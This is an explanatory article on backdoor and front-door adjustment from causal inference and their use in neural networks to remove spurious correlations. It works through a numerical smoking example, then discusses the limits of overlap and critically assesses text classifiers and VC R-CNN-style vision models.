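# Backdoor and front-door adjustment for removing bias from neural models: what each requires and what it costs

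## Confounders, causal diagrams and what an intervention means

Backdoor adjustment and front-door adjustment are two formulas from causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out the effects of causes from data. Each uses data collected without any intervention to estimate what would happen if someone intervened to set one variable. Since about 2020, researchers have also built the two formulas into neural networks, hoping to remove associations that a network learned from its training data but that don't hold elsewhere.

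Most photographs that contain a toilet also contain a sink because both are usually in bathrooms, not because one causes the other. A network trained on these photographs can score well by answering "yes" to a question about a sink whenever it detects a toilet, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for a photograph of an old toilet left on the pavement.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, make errors of this kind. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on questions about objects in photographs. Some of the objects were present, some were absent and unrelated to the scene, and some were absent but usually appear alongside what the photograph shows, such as a chair where there is only a table. Accuracy on the absent but expected objects was 8.4 to 38.4 percentage points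 below the average for the other two kinds. Some of these errors come from the wording of the question rather than from which objects usually appear together. When the question assumed the missing object was there ("What is the color of the chair?"), the best of the four models, Qwen2-VL, rejected the assumption only 59% of the time, compared with 87% correct when asked directly whether the object was there.

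*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how surroundings affect a model's recognition of objects that are present and its false reports of objects that are absent. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in odd places such as a warehouse. When shown a street with no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as it did for a random image with no hydrant. Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, reported absent objects in 6.8% of everyday photographs that contained a misleading cue and in 0.3% of those that did not. These figures describe the worst cue for each object, because Hosseini and colleagues searched through many cues and kept the one with the largest gap. That search inflates the result. GPT-4o-mini lost 20.4 points of recognition accuracy without its cues, but the largest gap among sixteen random orderings of the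 same images averaged 10.6 points, so about half of the drop is evidence of real dependence on the cues. Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds did not help, and it raised the rate of false reports on images with a cue in all three models tested.

### Causal diagrams and blocked paths

The usual story for explaining the theory concerns smoking. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, recounts how the tobacco industry resisted regulation around 1970. Smokers get more lung cancer, the industry granted, but perhaps some gene causes the cancer and also a craving for nicotine. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, added one more variable to the story, the tar that smoking leaves in the lungs. Write X for smoking, M for tar, Y for lung disease and U for the hidden trait. The assumed causes are then:

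X → M → Y

X ← U → Y

This is a causal diagram, a graph in which each arrow runs from a variable to another that it directly causes, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows. Leaving out a direct arrow from X to Y assumes that smoking harms people only through tar, and leaving out one from U to M assumes that the trait can affect tar only by making people smoke. Pearl conceded that observational data usually cannot test assumptions like these. If they are wrong, anything computed from the diagram may be wrong too.

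The trait U is a confounder, which means it influences both the input and the outcome and so creates an association between them that is not an effect of the input. Tar is a mediator, a variable through which X acts on Y. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into, as Y is in M → Y ← U. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path, so Y is not a collider on X → M → Y, where it is the endpoint.

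A path, in this vocabulary, is any succession of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path between X and Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, and X ← U → Y is the only one here. Association travels along a path unless something blocks it. By Pearl's definition, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains at least one variable that meets either of these conditions:

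- it is not a collider on that path, and it belongs to Z;
- it is a collider on that path, and neither it nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly, belongs to Z.

Putting a variable in Z means comparing only cases that share its value. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same trait blocks X ← U → Y. Comparing people with the same amount of tar blocks X → M → Y, which is a mistake when estimating the total effect of smoking, because the effect runs entirely along that path. A collider, by contrast, blocks a path by default, and controlling for it opens the path.

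Older textbooks defined a confounder without a causal diagram, as a variable that predicts the outcome, is associated with the exposure and does not lie on the causal path between them. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) pointed out shortcomings in such criteria when there are several potential confounders. A collider can meet these criteria, and adjusting for it then biases an estimate that was unbiased. The definition therefore has to refer to causes, which correlations alone cannot identify.

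### Observing a value and setting it

P(Y | X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases where X happened to have a certain value, while P(Y | do(X)) is the distribution of the outcome if somebody set X to that value from outside. The two differ in the bathroom case. Nearly all rooms with a toilet also have a sink, but putting toilets in randomly chosen rooms would not make sinks any more common there.

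Pearl made the idea of setting exact by reading a causal diagram as a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation fixes the variable's value from its direct causes and some random disturbance, so smoking is a function of the trait plus chance, tar a function of smoking plus chance, and so on. To intervene on X is to delete the equation for X, put a constant x in its place wherever X appears in the other equations, and leave those equations otherwise as they were. On the diagram, this erases every arrow into X. Pearl wrote the operation as set(X = x); the later literature writes do(X = x). In the smoking story the observed probabilities factor as

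P(u, x, m, y) = P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u)

and after the intervention as

P(u, m, y | do(x)) = P(u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u).

Only the factor P(x | u) has gone, the one that describes how the trait leads people to smoke.

*Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to train an image network on the do-quantity, compared the two distributions on the object labels of a large photograph collection. The estimated chance of a sink given a hair dryer fell when the dryer was treated as set, because towels and other bathroom fittings no longer dominated the surroundings. The chance of a person given a toilet rose, because people seldom appear in photographs with toilets and the do-version weights each surrounding object by how common it is in photographs overall, while the ordinary version weights it by how often it accompanies a toilet. Wang and colleagues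 had to treat the surrounding objects as the confounders, though they granted that the true common causes, such as the type of scene, are unrecorded and that objects are only partial traces of them.

With images, researchers can also try something closer to a physical intervention. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated the tendency of objects to appear together as a confounder C, with the backdoor path X ← C → Y, where X is the image and Y the model's answer. They used image-editing software to replace one object in a photograph with one that rarely appears alongside the others, then asked about a different object that they had meant to leave untouched. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the objects asked about dropped from 81.9% to 73.8%, and GPT-4o's from 79.1% to 75.5%. A model that relied only on those objects' pixels should have lost no accuracy. Editing may have caused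 some of the drop, since it can damage neighbouring objects or leave unnatural seams. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand and call the method an approximation to do(X).

A predictor trained on observed data learns P(Y | X), because that is what its training rewards. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write the standard objective as a search for the parameters θ that minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), where the sum runs over n training pairs of an input x and its right answer y, f is the model, and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. With the usual logarithmic penalty, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the average penalty is lowest when f outputs P(Y | X = x). Training therefore favours any feature that lowers this average, including blue water when most photographs of sea turtles show the sea and photographs of tortoises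 do not. The objective does not distinguish features that would still work after an intervention from those that would not. More data of the same kind improves the estimate of P(Y | X) but does not bring it closer to P(Y | do(X)).

### The smoking example in numbers

Suppose the hidden trait, smoking, tar and disease are each either present (1) or absent (0), with these made-up probabilities:

- P(U = 1) = 0.5
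- P(X = 1 | U) = 0.8 if U = 1, and 0.2 if U = 0
- P(M = 1 | X) = 0.9 if X = 1, and 0.1 if X = 0
- P(Y = 1 | M, U) = 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.4U

Tar and the trait each add 0.4 to the risk of disease. A smoker with the trait has tar nine times in ten and so falls ill with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.86. Without the trait, a smoker's risk is 0.46. For non-smokers the risks are 0.54 with the trait and 0.14 without. In a population of 1,000 people, half of whom have the trait, that comes to:

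| | With the trait | Without the trait | Everyone | Rate of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed smokers | 344 ill of 400 | 46 ill of 100 | 390 ill of 500 | 0.78 |
| Observed non-smokers | 54 ill of 100 | 56 ill of 400 | 110 ill of 500 | 0.22 |
| Everyone made to smoke | 430 ill of 500 | 230 ill of 500 | 660 ill of 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Everyone kept from smoking | 270 ill of 500 | 70 ill of 500 | 340 ill of 1,000 | 0.34 |

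So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.78 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.22, a difference of 0.56. Under intervention, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.66 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.34, a difference of 0.32. The gap of 0.24 between these two differences is the bias that an adjustment has to remove.

The risk within each group is the same whether people chose to smoke or somebody made them; 86% of smokers with the trait fall ill in both cases. What changes is the share of smokers and non-smokers who have the trait. When people choose for themselves, four in five smokers have it, against one in five non-smokers. Since the trait adds 0.4 to the risk, this imbalance contributes 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24 to the observed difference in risk. The real effect of smoking runs through tar and is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32.

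The figure of 0.78 is the right one for an insurer who wants to know how many of its smoking customers will fall ill, and 0.66 would be less accurate. But 0.78 would mislead a government deciding whether to ban cigarettes, or anyone who applies it to a population where the trait and the habit no longer go together. Similarly, the network that infers sinks from toilets predicts well as long as the photographs keep coming from the same source.

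Here the confounder exaggerates a real effect, but it can also hide one or reverse its sign. Khamseh uses invented figures to show this. In them, 15% of smokers and about 90% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so smoking appears to be strongly protective. Under intervention, the rates are 54.75% for smoking and 50.25% for not smoking, so smoking actually raises the risk in that population.

The example also shows how selecting on a collider, here disease, can create an association between its causes. Among all smokers, tar and the trait are unrelated: 80% have the trait whether or not they have tar. Among smokers who fell ill, the share with the trait is 88% for those with tar and 95% for those without. The share is higher without tar because the trait probably caused the illness in those smokers.

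Backdoor adjustment removes the 0.24 by measuring the trait and averaging the risks, weighted by how common the trait is in the whole population. Front-door adjustment leaves the trait unmeasured and estimates the effect by combining two steps, smoking to tar and tar to disease. Pearl set out both methods in a 1995 paper, where he credited the backdoor criterion to a comment he had published two years earlier.

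## What backdoor adjustment needs: measured confounders

If somebody had recorded the hidden trait for every person in the smoking example, the data already collected would be enough to compute the effect of smoking. With Z for a confounder whose values are known, the backdoor adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

Backdoor adjustment predicts the outcome separately for each value of the confounder, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population.

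### Where the formula comes from

Deleting the arrow into X leaves the smoking diagram with the probabilities P(u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u). Tar depends only on smoking, and disease only on tar and the trait, so summing over tar gives

Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m, u) = P(y | x, u).

Summing over the trait as well gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u).

The same split works for ordinary prediction. By the rules of probability,

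P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x).

The two lines differ only in the weights, which are P(u) in one and P(u | x) in the other. *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery* (Gultchin, Kusner and colleagues, 2020) points out that the intervention breaks the link between X and its causes, so the value of X no longer gives information about the confounder.

For smokers in the example, the risk is 0.46 without the trait and 0.86 with it. Weighting these risks by P(u | x), which is 0.2 and 0.8, gives the observed rate of 0.78. Weighting them by P(u), which is 0.5 and 0.5, gives the adjusted risk of 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.66.

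The adjusted risk applies to the population whose trait frequencies were used as weights. In a country where only one person in five has the trait, making everyone smoke would give a risk of 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.54.

### Which variables to adjust for

The formula is correct for any set of variables Z that meets the backdoor criterion, which has two conditions:

- no variable in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect;
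- Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

Blocking every path usually takes fewer variables than listing every cause. Suppose the trait leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving for nicotine, so that the backdoor path is X ← craving ← U → Y. Adjusting for the craving blocks this path, so the trait can stay unmeasured. Some backdoor paths need no adjustment. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example X ← A → B ← C → Y, where the collider B already blocks the path.

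The backdoor criterion forbids adjusting for effects of X, including mediators such as tar. Adjusting for tar as well as the trait would reduce the estimated effect of smoking to zero. The criterion is stricter than necessary, since adjusting for some effects of X is harmless. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) gives an example, but adds that adjusting for that variable wasn't needed anyway.

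Colliders are harder to spot, because a collider can take its value long before X does. Suppose that family wealth alone decides which pupils take riding lessons, and that talent alone decides who passes a maths exam. Half the pupils are wealthy, half are talented, and the two are unrelated. Some years earlier a selective school admitted pupils with a probability of 0.1, plus 0.4 for the wealthy and another 0.4 for the talented. Assume the school itself affects neither the riding nor the exam. The diagram is

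riding ← wealth → school ← talent → exam.

Riding has no effect on maths results, and the raw comparison correctly shows none, since half of riders and half of non-riders pass. Adjusting for the school introduces bias. Among the school's pupils, 64% of riders pass against 83% of non-riders, because a pupil who got in without wealth probably got in on talent. Among pupils elsewhere, the rates are 17% and 36%. The adjusted estimate of riding's effect is −0.19, which is entirely bias.

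Leaving the school out of the adjustment solves the problem, and so does adding talent. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes a similar diagram in which adjusting for either of the two outer causes closes the path again. Adjusting for more variables is therefore not always safer. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns against the common habit of adjusting for everything measured before the treatment, and recommends keeping only variables that are direct or indirect causes of X, Y or both. This rule excludes the school, which causes neither, but applying it requires some knowledge of the diagram.

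### What it means to specify the confounder's values

To use the formula, a researcher has to define the confounder as a specific variable. "Type of room", with the values bathroom, kitchen, bedroom and other, is specific enough, but "context" is too vague. Each training case needs a value of that variable, because the estimate of P(Y | X, z) comes from cases grouped by z. New cases don't need one, since the formula averages over all the values at prediction time.

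The overall frequencies P(z) are easy to count for a single confounder with a few values. With several confounders, z is a combination of their values, and each added confounder multiplies the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no confounders give 1,024 combinations, and backdoor adjustment needs the frequency of each one and enough cases of it to make a prediction.

The data must also have overlap, meaning that every value of X under study can occur with every value of the confounder found in the population. If everyone with the trait smoked, we would have no data on the risk of disease for non-smokers with the trait, and could not compute P(Y | do(X = 0)) without further assumptions. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. A model trained on the remaining cases would still output a number for the missing group, but that number would reflect the form of the model and not any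 observation of that group.

### Why overlap fails for images and text

Adding variables makes it more likely that the true confounders are among them, but it also makes X easier to predict from those variables, and overlap fails when X becomes perfectly predictable. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how severe this conflict is. They studied strict overlap, which requires the probability of treatment (a yes-or-no X) given the covariates (the measured background variables) to lie between η and 1 − η in every case, for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators rely on this condition for their guarantees.

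If strict overlap holds, no classifier can predict the treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η, so a very accurate classifier is evidence against it. Researchers often respond by dropping the cases whose treatment is too predictable, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that the share they can keep is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. If a classifier is right 99% of the time and the analysis requires at least a 10% chance of each treatment (η = 0.1), researchers must drop at least nine in ten cases.

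Their main theorem limits how far the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the groups are equal in size, η = 0.1, and the covariates are uncorrelated within each group with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the group means is at most about 2.67/√p, where p is the number of covariates. That allows 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. The limit is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, but an observational dataset with thousands of separate features would still have to look almost like a randomised experiment to meet it.

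Backdoor adjustment fails completely when X is a whole image and the confounder Z is its background, because the image shows the background. In Liu and colleagues' example of sea turtles and tortoises, the formula for a photograph of a turtle in blue water includes the term P(Y | X = this photograph, Z = dry land), but this photograph cannot have a dry-land background. For the background it does have, P(Y | X, z) equals P(Y | X), so the data give only the ordinary prediction.

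A researcher can avoid this problem by defining X as only part of the image, such as the animal's shape. Shape and background can vary separately, so overlap then requires only that some turtles are photographed on land and some tortoises near water. The difficulty is then separating the animal from its surroundings inside the model.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study the reverse arrangement, in which X is one attribute of a text and the confounders are elsewhere in it. Their example is the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly it gets a reply. Topic and writing level may influence both, and nobody knows in advance which aspects of the text matter. Adjusting for the whole text avoids having to choose among them, but the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text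 is always 0 or 1.

To fix this, they adjust for a summary of the text that leaves out information that only reveals the tone. They train a language model to predict the outcome twice for each text, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and use the two predictions as the summary. A separate model estimates the probability that the text is polite from these predictions, and a standard estimator combines the outputs of both models in a way that tolerates moderate errors in each.

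Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome so that they knew the true effect, which was either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the new method's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used only the outcome predictions. The simpler method did better in one setting, where noise and confounding were both low and the true effect was zero. The simpler method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs. The new method's intervals did so in 57% to 87% of runs, still short of the intended 95%.

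When the method was applied to real complaints about financial companies, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but the adjusted estimate was that politeness raised the chance by 20 points. The true effect is unknown. The method also assumes that overlap holds after the tone-only information is removed, and it would fail if topic alone determined whether people were polite.

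### The cost of an imperfect label

The recorded value of a confounder is often a guess, such as a gender inferred from a first name. Suppose that in the smoking example a label matches the true trait for 90% of people, and that its errors are unrelated to anything else. Adjusting for the label means comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same label, but these groups still differ in how often they have the trait. Among people labelled as having it, 97% of smokers and 69% of non-smokers do. Among those labelled as lacking it, 31% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers have it. Smokers labelled as lacking the trait are quite likely to be mislabelled, because most smokers have it.

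The gap in the trait is therefore 28 percentage points within each label, down from 60 in the raw data. Since the trait adds 0.4 to the risk, a bias of 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11 remains. The adjusted effect is 0.43, against a true effect of 0.32 and a raw difference of 0.56, so a label that is right nine times in ten removes only about half of the bias. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Accuracy of the label | Adjusted effect | Share of the bias that remains |
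|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.33 | 6% |
| 95% | 0.38 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.43 | 47% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 74% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.56 | 100% |

These shares depend on the example's numbers and on the errors being random. They are a reason for caution with image networks, which usually have no recorded confounder and rely on a confounder dictionary, a fixed table of feature vectors that stand in for the confounder's values.

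### Text classifiers with a recorded confounder

The clearest tests of the formula in a predictive model come from text classification in the 2010s, when researchers could look up the confounder for every training case. The models were logistic regressions, which score a text by adding up a weight for each word, and they are now mainly of historical interest. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) wanted a classifier that stayed accurate when the relation between the confounder and the label changed after training. They made no causal claim, and remarked that it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to belong to a class.

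In their main experiment, the classifier predicted from a person's tweets whether the person lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They drew training and test sets from 6,000 users split evenly by city and gender, varying the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90% while keeping the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers fixed. In the worst mismatches, nearly all the men lived in one city in the training set and in the other city in the test set.

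The adjusted classifier received the user's gender as an extra feature during training. It did not receive the gender of new users, so it computed one prediction as if the user were a man and another as if the user were a woman, then averaged the two, weighting each by that gender's overall frequency. Landeiro and Culotta also tried a stronger adjustment that multiplied the gender feature by ten. This kind of logistic regression penalises large weights, so increasing the feature's value lets gender have the same effect on the prediction with a smaller penalty, and the model relies less on gender-related words.

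In the most mismatched sets, the stronger version was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a plain classifier, and in one setting accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. With no mismatch, it was about 2 points less accurate. The version without the multiplier was about 15 points worse than the stronger one at the extremes, so most of the gain came from the tuning. The averaging step cannot have contributed much, because gender only adds a constant to this model's score. Averaging over gender moves the cut-off between the two cities but does not change the ranking of users. The method instead changed the weights learned in training. The weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" fell almost to zero, while place words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs.

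The method can work even though tweets reveal so much about gender, because it assumes that gender shifts the score by the same amount for every text. That assumption lets the model estimate scores for combinations of text and gender that are missing from the data.

A simpler remedy, discarding training cases until city and gender were unrelated, did equally well on the most mismatched Twitter sets. On film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror, it did about ten points worse than the other methods because it had to discard so much data.

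The third dataset contained speeches from the Canadian Parliament. The task was to identify the speaker's party, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. All the Liberals in the training data were in government and all those in the test data were in opposition, so the original training data had no overlap. When Landeiro and Culotta added five cases from the later parliament, discarding data beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. The adjusted classifier overtook it once there were 58 new cases.

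Changes of this kind also happen gradually. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), a classifier identified the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as a confounding topic. As the gap between training and test data grew, the plain classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.785 to 0.64. At the largest gap, the adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher. But adjusting for the reviewer's gender in Yelp reviews made predictions slightly worse. The reviews showed little sign of gender, so there was little bias to remove, and the extra feature made the model more likely to fit noise.

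All of these experiments relied on recorded values of the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, studied what happens when another classifier has to predict those values. They first deliberately corrupted the gender labels in the Twitter data. The standard deviation of the F1 score across the different mismatches rose from 0.028 with correct labels to 0.062 with 20% of the labels wrong, so the classifier had lost much of its stability.

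Random errors in the predicted confounder make it look less closely related to the outcome than it is, so the adjustment removes too little bias. Landeiro and Culotta used the gender classifier's error rate to estimate the true correlation between gender and city, then changed some of the predicted genders until the correlation in the training data was close to that estimate. With a classifier whose F1 score was 0.784, this improved the city predictions by 10 to 15 points in the most extreme mismatches and nearly matched the results with recorded gender. The standard deviation fell from 0.064 to 0.021.

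The correction needs a reasonably good gender classifier. When that classifier's score dropped to 0.557, the standard deviation was 0.124 with the correction and 0.072 without it. On the harder task of detecting smokers from their tweets, both the corrected version and adjustment with recorded gender scored about 5 points below the best alternative when the training and test data matched.

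## How neural networks carry out backdoor adjustment

Photographs rarely come with a recorded confounder like the gender labels that Landeiro and Culotta used, and it is often unclear what to record. Most neural versions of backdoor adjustment therefore use a confounder dictionary. Many of them follow the design of VC R-CNN, the network introduced in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, and researchers were still using VC R-CNN's main components in 2026.

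### VC R-CNN step by step

An R-CNN (region-based convolutional neural network) converts each region of a photograph, such as the box around a chair, into a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what the region contains. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on photographs in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. Each training example was a pair of regions, X and Y, from the same photograph, and the network had to predict the kind of object in Y. They wanted the network to learn P(Y | do(X)), so that the feature vector for a toilet would not summarize the sinks and towels around it.

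The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before training, an existing object detector converts every marked object into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The average vector for each kind of object becomes one entry in the dictionary, so there is an entry for toasters, another for sinks, and so on up to 80. The dictionary then stays fixed.
2. For a pair of regions with features x and y, the network gives each of the 80 possible labels a score, W1·x + W2·g(z). Here z is a dictionary entry, W1 and W2 are tables of learned weights, and g(z) is a version of the entry that may depend on y.
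3. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.
4. Backdoor adjustment calls for the average of these probabilities over all 80 entries, weighted by P(z), the overall frequency of each kind of object.
5. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the averaged probability of the correct label. A second penalty applies when the network misidentifies the object in X.

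After training, Wang and colleagues kept only the feature vectors and attached them to the features that other models already used to caption photographs or answer questions about them. The new features helped only when used alongside the old ones. Replacing the old features with the new ones in a captioning model called Up-Down lowered its score from 122.3 to 115.2.

The dictionary treats the confounder as a variable with one value at a time, but a bathroom photograph can contain a sink, a towel and a toothbrush together.

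### Moving the average inside the softmax

Wang and colleagues considered that the average in step 4 required too much computation, so they replaced it with an approximation from earlier work on image captioning, the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM). A weighted geometric mean raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, whereas an ordinary weighted average multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. The geometric means for all the labels may not sum to 1, so the last step divides each one by their total.

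For softmax outputs, the geometric mean has a convenient form. If f_k(z) is the score of label k given entry z, then

Π_z [exp f_k(z)]^P(z) = exp( Σ_z P(z) f_k(z) ).

The denominators of the softmax are the same for every label, so they cancel in the final division. The NWGM is therefore exactly the softmax of the averaged scores. The approximation lies in using it instead of the ordinary average:

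Σ_z P(z) softmax(f(x, z)) ≈ softmax( Σ_z P(z) f(x, z) ).

Averaging the probabilities and averaging the scores can give considerably different results. For example, a yes-or-no question might have a confounder with two equally common values, where the score for "yes" relative to "no" is 4 under one value and −2 under the other. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55. The average score is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the average score is still 1, but the two methods nearly agree, at 0.72 and 0.73.

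The approximation can reverse the answer. If three equally common confounder values give scores of 5, −2 and −2, the true average is 0.41, but the approximation is 0.58. The error tends to grow with the spread of the scores, so the approximation is least reliable when the confounder strongly affects the prediction.

*Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025), a paper on finding described objects in first-person video, derives the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM) approximation from the relation between arithmetic and geometric means. These means are close only when the averaged numbers are close to one another. Researchers still use the NWGM widely, including for front-door adjustment with prompted language models.

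With a dictionary of 80 entries, the NWGM approximation saves little computation. Multiplying W1 by x takes about 82,000 multiplications, done once per pair. If g(z) does not depend on the input, the exact average adds only 80 softmaxes of 80 numbers each, or 6,400 exponentials. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin lesions, cites the NWGM, but its formula averages the softmax outputs directly, weighting all the entries in a learned dictionary equally.

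### When the confounder term becomes a constant

Putting VC R-CNN's additive scores into the approximation gives

softmax( W1·x + W2·Σ_z P(z) g(z) ).

If g(z) does not depend on the input, the second term is the same for every photograph, because the dictionary, the frequencies and W2 are all fixed once training ends. For example, if two dictionary entries add 1 and −1 to the score for "sink", and their frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, the second term adds 0.4 to that score for every photograph.

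Ordinary classifiers also have learned constants of this kind, called bias terms. The "adjusted" model can therefore make exactly the same set of predictions as an ordinary classifier with a bias term. When both learn from the same examples with the same penalty, there is no reason to expect the adjusted one to remove any confounding. This is an inference from the equations that Wang and colleagues do not draw.

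The averaging step in Landeiro and Culotta's text classifier also added only a constant, but their classifier had learned its word weights from cases with a recorded gender. VC R-CNN's training penalty does not use a recorded z for each pair, even though the photographs come with labels for the surrounding objects. As in ordinary training, the penalty is lowest when the averaged output matches the observed distribution. Computing the average exactly would not solve this problem, because the backdoor formula gives P(Y | do(X)) only if P(Y | X, z) is correct, and nothing in this training ties a dictionary entry to the cases where that value of the confounder occurred. Wang and colleagues tried a variant that built the dictionary from the context in each image, but its training was unstable.

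VC R-CNN makes the confounder term vary with the input by using attention, a set of weights that sum to 1 and that the network computes for each input. An entry z gets a large attention weight when it scores as similar to the input in a learned comparison, and its weight in the average is that attention weight times P(z). The entries are therefore no longer weighted by P(z) alone, and weighting by P(z) is the only thing that distinguishes backdoor adjustment from ordinary prediction.

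The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a general version of this recipe in which the extra weight represents the probability that the input belongs to a given stratum, a group of cases with the same confounder value. If that description is accurate, the extra weight is P(z | x). Many systems also assume that all confounder values are equally common. The combined weights are then proportional to P(z | x), the weights of ordinary prediction. Some systems in the survey set the extra weight to 1, which brings back the constant if their scores are additive.

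VC R-CNN is further complicated by its attention weights, which depend on y, the features of the region whose label the network is trying to predict, and not on x. The confounder term can therefore carry information from an object's appearance to its label, which is ordinary object recognition. Wang and colleagues chose this design deliberately, arguing that the prediction for Y should reflect Y's own features.

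They also examined which entries received the most weight. For a sink and a dining table, the toaster entry had a weight of 0.75 and the refrigerator entry 0.11, which they took as a sign that the network had detected the kitchen setting the two objects share. Other cases made less sense. The giraffe entry received the most weight for a dog and a vase, and the skateboard entry received the most for a chair and a fork.

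### Testing the argument on VC R-CNN's results

If the confounder term without attention is only a constant, removing the attention should return performance to that of a network trained without intervention. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system. The table shows results for AoANet, a captioning model, and MCAN, which answers questions about images. The captioning score, CIDEr-D, measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people.

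| Training of the added features | Captioning (CIDEr-D) | Question answering (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 128.6 | 67.4 |
| Overall frequencies, no attention | 128.9 | 67.2 |
| Attention with a random dictionary | 127.5 | 66.9 |
| Attention, no collider filter | 131.5 | 67.7 |
| Complete method | 131.6 | 67.7 |

Using only the overall frequencies, as the backdoor formula prescribes, made almost no difference. Compared with no intervention, the captioning score was 0.3 higher and the question-answering score 0.2 lower. The whole gain of 3.0 in captioning depended on attention. The table gives no spread across training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

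Wang and colleagues interpret these results differently. They take the lower scores when attention is removed or the dictionary is randomized as evidence that their implementation of the intervention works. They say attention selects the confounders that matter for a particular pair of objects.

In captioning, a dictionary of 80 random vectors scored 4.1 points below the real dictionary of average object features, so those features must contribute something. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that attention helped only by giving the network an additional path from Y's features to Y's label, because the learned weights could in principle make random vectors serve that purpose just as well. The average object features might help by making the network easier to train, whether or not they represent a confounder.

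The collider filter was a separate network, trained on artificial cause-and-effect data, that estimated whether an object's features were a cause of a dictionary entry. Wang and colleagues used it to discard a few training samples that showed strong signs of a collider. Discarding them changed the captioning score by only 0.1. The researchers suggest that the filter may be inaccurate on real image features, or that the attention may already have learned to choose reasonable confounders.

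The captioning test used photographs from the same collection as the training set, so it is a poor test of whether the method removed confounding. Since P(Y | X) is the best predictor for cases from the same source, successful adjustment should slightly lower accuracy on such a test, as Landeiro and Culotta found. A gain suggests richer features or less overfitting.

Counts of invented objects in captions are more relevant. The share of AoANet's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 10.4% without intervention to 8.8% with the complete method, but features trained only to recognise objects, not to predict their neighbours, reduced it to 9.5%. For Up-Down, the share was 11.2% without intervention, 10.3% with the complete method and 12.0% with the recognition-only features.

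Later systems have moved further from the original formula. In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They found that LLaVA's features for a dining table were close to those of the ten objects that most often appear with one. This clustering was minimal in the image encoder's output and appeared after the projector, the layer that converts image features into a form the language model can use. They added a module to the projector and another to the language model's final layer. Each contains a dictionary of average object features, computed from 5,000 samples of LLaVA's training data.

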